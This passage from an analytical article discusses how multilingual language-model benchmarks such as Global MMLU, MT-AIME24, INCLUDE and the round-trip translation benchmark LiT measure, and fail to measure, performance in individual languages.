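| Qwen3 14B | 78.8 | 52.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52.3 | 31.0 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34.5 | 30.5 | 4.0 |

Qwen2.5 beats Gemma 3 27B by three points in English, but its average is 11 points lower. Someone who chose between them by English score would pick the worse model for most of the 61 languages, at least on this test.

The gap alone is a poor guide too. Gemma 3 12B has the smallest gap in the table because it does badly even in English. Its English score is well below the 4B version's 51.1%, which suggests that something went wrong in the run. The gap also doesn't shrink steadily as models grow. Among the Qwen3 models, it widens from 21.3 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 29.6 at 4 billion, then narrows to 25.9 at 14 billion. Over the same range, the average score rises from 31.0% to 52.9%. The smallest model is close to guessing in most languages,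 so its scores in them can't fall much further.

The gap also depends on the skill being tested. GPT-4o's average is 2.3 points below its English score on MMLU, but 11.2 points below on natural language inference and 10.8 below on HellaSwag. GPT-4o was tested in a different format from the open models, so its scores are not comparable with theirs. Anthropic's 42-language average comes from a version of MMLU. If newer models behave like GPT-4o, reporting only MMLU makes their scores in other languages look unusually close to English.

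Because the questions are the same in every language, Han and colleagues can also measure whether a model gives the same answers in different languages, which helps explain low scores. If a model gets the same questions wrong in English and Bengali, it probably lacks the knowledge. If it gets them right in English but wrong in Bengali, either it can't use its knowledge in Bengali or the translation is faulty.

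### Do the usual tests measure language?

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) argues that the tests developers normally use have little to do with language ability. It examines two of these tests. MT-AIME24 consists of competition mathematics problems translated from English, and INCLUDE consists of multiple-choice questions from native sources about regional knowledge.

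The researchers tested six open-weight models, the ordinary and "thinking" versions of Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp and Qwen3 235B. The thinking versions write out their reasoning before they answer. For comparison, the researchers used ratings from LMArena, a site where people ask models questions and judge the answers. They also measured round-trip translation, in which a model translates an English text into another language and back, and a judge checks how much of the meaning is left.

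| Test | Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 | LMArena ratings | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE | LMArena ratings | −0.26 |
| Round-trip translation | LMArena ratings | 0.94 |
| MT-AIME24 | AIME25, mathematics in English | 0.94 |
| INCLUDE | MMLU-Pro, knowledge in English | 0.83 |

The thinking versions scored more than 20 points higher than the ordinary ones on MT-AIME24, but LMArena's users often did not prefer them. Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that higher scores mostly reflect better mathematics on MT-AIME24 and more factual knowledge on INCLUDE.

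Six models are very few for such a conclusion. With six items, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{35},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. A correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings are the same except for one swapped pair of neighbours. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around −0.09 runs from about −0.8 to 0.8, so the true relationship between MT-AIME24 and users' ratings could be strong in either direction. The six are also three pairs of closely related models, which makes the evidence weaker still. Skorobogat and colleagues say that they present the correlations to show a contrast in direction, not as tests that stand alone.

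The choice of models also matters. Comparing thinking and ordinary versions isolates a change that helps mathematics much more than conversation. Newer generations of models usually improve at both, and Skorobogat and colleagues accept that the usual tests can appear to track progress in languages when generations are compared.

They also classified all the mistakes that the thinking version of Qwen3 made in 11 languages. In French, Russian and Thai, every mistake on MT-AIME24 came from faulty reasoning rather than from misunderstanding the question. In Bengali and Chinese, more than 96% of the mistakes on INCLUDE came from missing knowledge. The models they examined also reasoned almost entirely in English, whatever the language of the question.

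This is a good argument against using the average on such a test to decide which model is best at languages, but a weaker one against using the test to find one model's weak languages. When the mathematics is the same in every language, a low score in one of them still needs an explanation. For example, GPT OSS 20B still has a gap of 18.4 points in Swahili on the corrected MGSM. Missing knowledge also matters to users. If a model wrongly answers a Bengali speaker's question about Bangladesh, it hardly helps that person that the model understood the question.

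### Eight chains of languages

Skorobogat and colleagues built a benchmark called Lost in Translation (LiT) that uses round-trip translation. It has 200 English texts, of which 20% are academic abstracts, 60% test implied meaning, politeness and similar features, and 20% are informal. The model translates each text through a chain of four languages and then back into English. There are eight chains, so the benchmark has 1,600 items.

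Another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the final English text with the original. It takes off 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one that changes the meaning, and 25 for a critical one, such as invented content. A text needs at least 80 points to pass, so if it starts with 100, one critical error fails it. The table gives the percentage of texts that pass. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B are the ordinary versions, and Qwen3.5 397B is the thinking version.

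| Chain | Languages, in order | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Russian | 95.0 | 90.5 | 91.0 |
| Central Europe | Romanian, Hungarian, German, Polish | 98.0 | 90.5 | 92.0 |
| Near East | Bulgarian, Greek, Turkish, Persian | 98.0 | 86.0 | 85.5 |
| Northern Europe | Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish, Lithuanian | 95.5 | 61.5 | 87.0 |
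| South-East Asia | Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese, Tagalog | 93.0 | 92.5 | 82.0 |
| South Asia | Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Punjabi | 95.5 | 90.0 | 77.0 |
| Africa | Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | 78.5 | 60.0 | 41.0 |
| South America | Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | 40.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 |
| Average | | 86.7 | 71.9 | 71.3 |

The benchmark classes the first three chains as high-resource, the next three as medium and the last two as low. Gemini 3 Flash averages 97.0, 94.7 and 59.2 on these levels. Most of the other models fall much further. The thinking version of GLM-5 drops from 89.8 to 80.0 to 18.8, and the ordinary DeepSeek V3.2-Exp from 81.3 to 57.7 to 1.0. DeepSeek's overall average of 52.4 does not show that it passes about four texts in five on the high-resource chains and almost none on the low-resource ones.

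Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 have nearly the same overall average, but their scores differ widely by region. Qwen3.5 is 25.5 points ahead in Northern Europe, while Gemma 4 is 13 points ahead in South Asia and 19 ahead in Africa. Even the average for the low-resource level combines very different scores. Gemma 4's 32.0 is the mean of 60.0 in the African chain and 4.0 in the South American one.

Pass rates also vary with the type of text. Averaged over all the models, 61.5% of translations pass when the text tests basic meaning, but only 30.8% pass when it is informal. A model that translates a scientific abstract well may still lose the meaning of a casual message.

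### Is round-trip translation a fair measure?

The method needs no reference translations, which are expensive and hard to obtain in languages such as Guarani. The judge also needs to read only English, so it can assess a Guarani chain even if its Guarani is no better than the model's.

The second advantage is also a weakness, because the judge sees only the final translation. A stiff or impolite sentence in Quechua can still translate back into good English. A model could even write Spanish when the task calls for Quechua and keep the meaning intact. Nemotron 3 Nano, the weakest model in the study, may have done something like this. It passed nine of the 200 texts in the South American chain but none in the Near Eastern one, whose languages all have much more data. Nine texts are too few to be sure without reading the intermediate translations.

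To address the old criticism that round trips hide bad translations, Skorobogat and colleagues wrote 60 more texts full of idioms, ambiguous words and confusing sentence structures and ran them through the same eight chains. The models ranked in much the same order as on the main benchmark, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96 depending on the type of text. In the translations the researchers read, stronger models often kept an awkward phrase from an earlier step instead of repairing it.

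The second finding answers part of the criticism, since errors that stay in the text can still reach the judge. The first is less helpful because both sets of texts go through the same chains and are scored the same way. Any flaw in round-trip translation would affect both, and the rankings could still agree. Having native speakers rate the intermediate texts would be a stronger check.

The comparison with users' ratings has a similar limit. In that test, the models translated into one language at a time instead of through a chain, and all seven languages (Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish) have a great deal of data. The 0.94 is therefore no evidence that the scores for the African and South American chains match what speakers of those languages would think.

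LiT may partly measure reasoning too. In the full results, the thinking version passes more texts than the ordinary one in five of the seven models that have both, by 5.3 to 16.5 points, and is only about a point behind in the other two. Yet one of the paper's main findings is that reasoning often makes translation worse. Either reasoning helps a model translate, or LiT is partly a test of reasoning, which is what Skorobogat and colleagues object to in the usual tests.

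Translation is also only one use of a model. All the texts in LiT begin in English, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can answer a question a Hausa speaker would ask, or write a letter a Hausa speaker would send. Skorobogat and colleagues themselves call for tests in which models write directly in a language, without starting from English. Until such tests exist, LiT is best read as a measure of how much meaning a model loses in translation. This is useful because a model that loses most of the meaning in a language is unlikely to be much good for anything else in it.

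### Looking up one language

What a reader can learn about a particular language depends on how its score was combined with others. Suppose a model averages $\bar{s}$ over $L$ languages and scores at most $m$ in any of them. Then its score in language $\ell$ must be at least

$$s_\ell \ge L\bar{s} - (L-1)m.$$

If Fable 5.1 scores no higher than 96% in any language, its average of 93.0% across MILU's 11 languages means that it scores at least $11 \times 93 - 10 \times 96 = 63\%$ in Hindi. The same calculation for Yoruba on Global MMLU, where it averages 94% across 42 languages, gives a minimum of $42 \times 94 - 41 \times 96 = 12\%$, which is worse than guessing among four answers. Fable 5.1 almost certainly does much better than that in Yoruba, but this can't be confirmed from the published average. Adding languages to a benchmark makes the average look more comprehensive, but readers can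 then infer less from it about the score in each language.

A chain of translations works differently, because one bad step can ruin the result. A high score therefore suggests that the model handles every language in the chain well. Gemini 3 Flash passes 95.5% of the texts in the Northern European chain, so it must rarely lose the meaning in Finnish, unless a later step restores it. But a low score doesn't show which language is responsible. Gemma 4's 61.5% on the same chain could be due to Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish or Lithuanian, or to small losses in all four.

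The South American chain has the same problem. Even if Portuguese, Spanish and the return to English cause no losses, Gemini 3 Flash's 40% result could mean that about 63% of texts survive each of Quechua and Guarani ($0.63 \times 0.63 \approx 0.40$), or that Quechua causes no losses and Guarani causes all of them. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that the chains obscure performance in single languages and suggest testing each language separately in future.

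Neither kind of result says much about performance in Yoruba. Yoruba isn't in any of LiT's chains, and it is one of 42 languages averaged into a single score in Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's documentation encourages customers to run their own tests in the languages they need. A customer who ran Global MMLU in Yoruba would mostly repeat work Anthropic has already done, because Anthropic could get a Yoruba score by sorting the answers behind its average by language.
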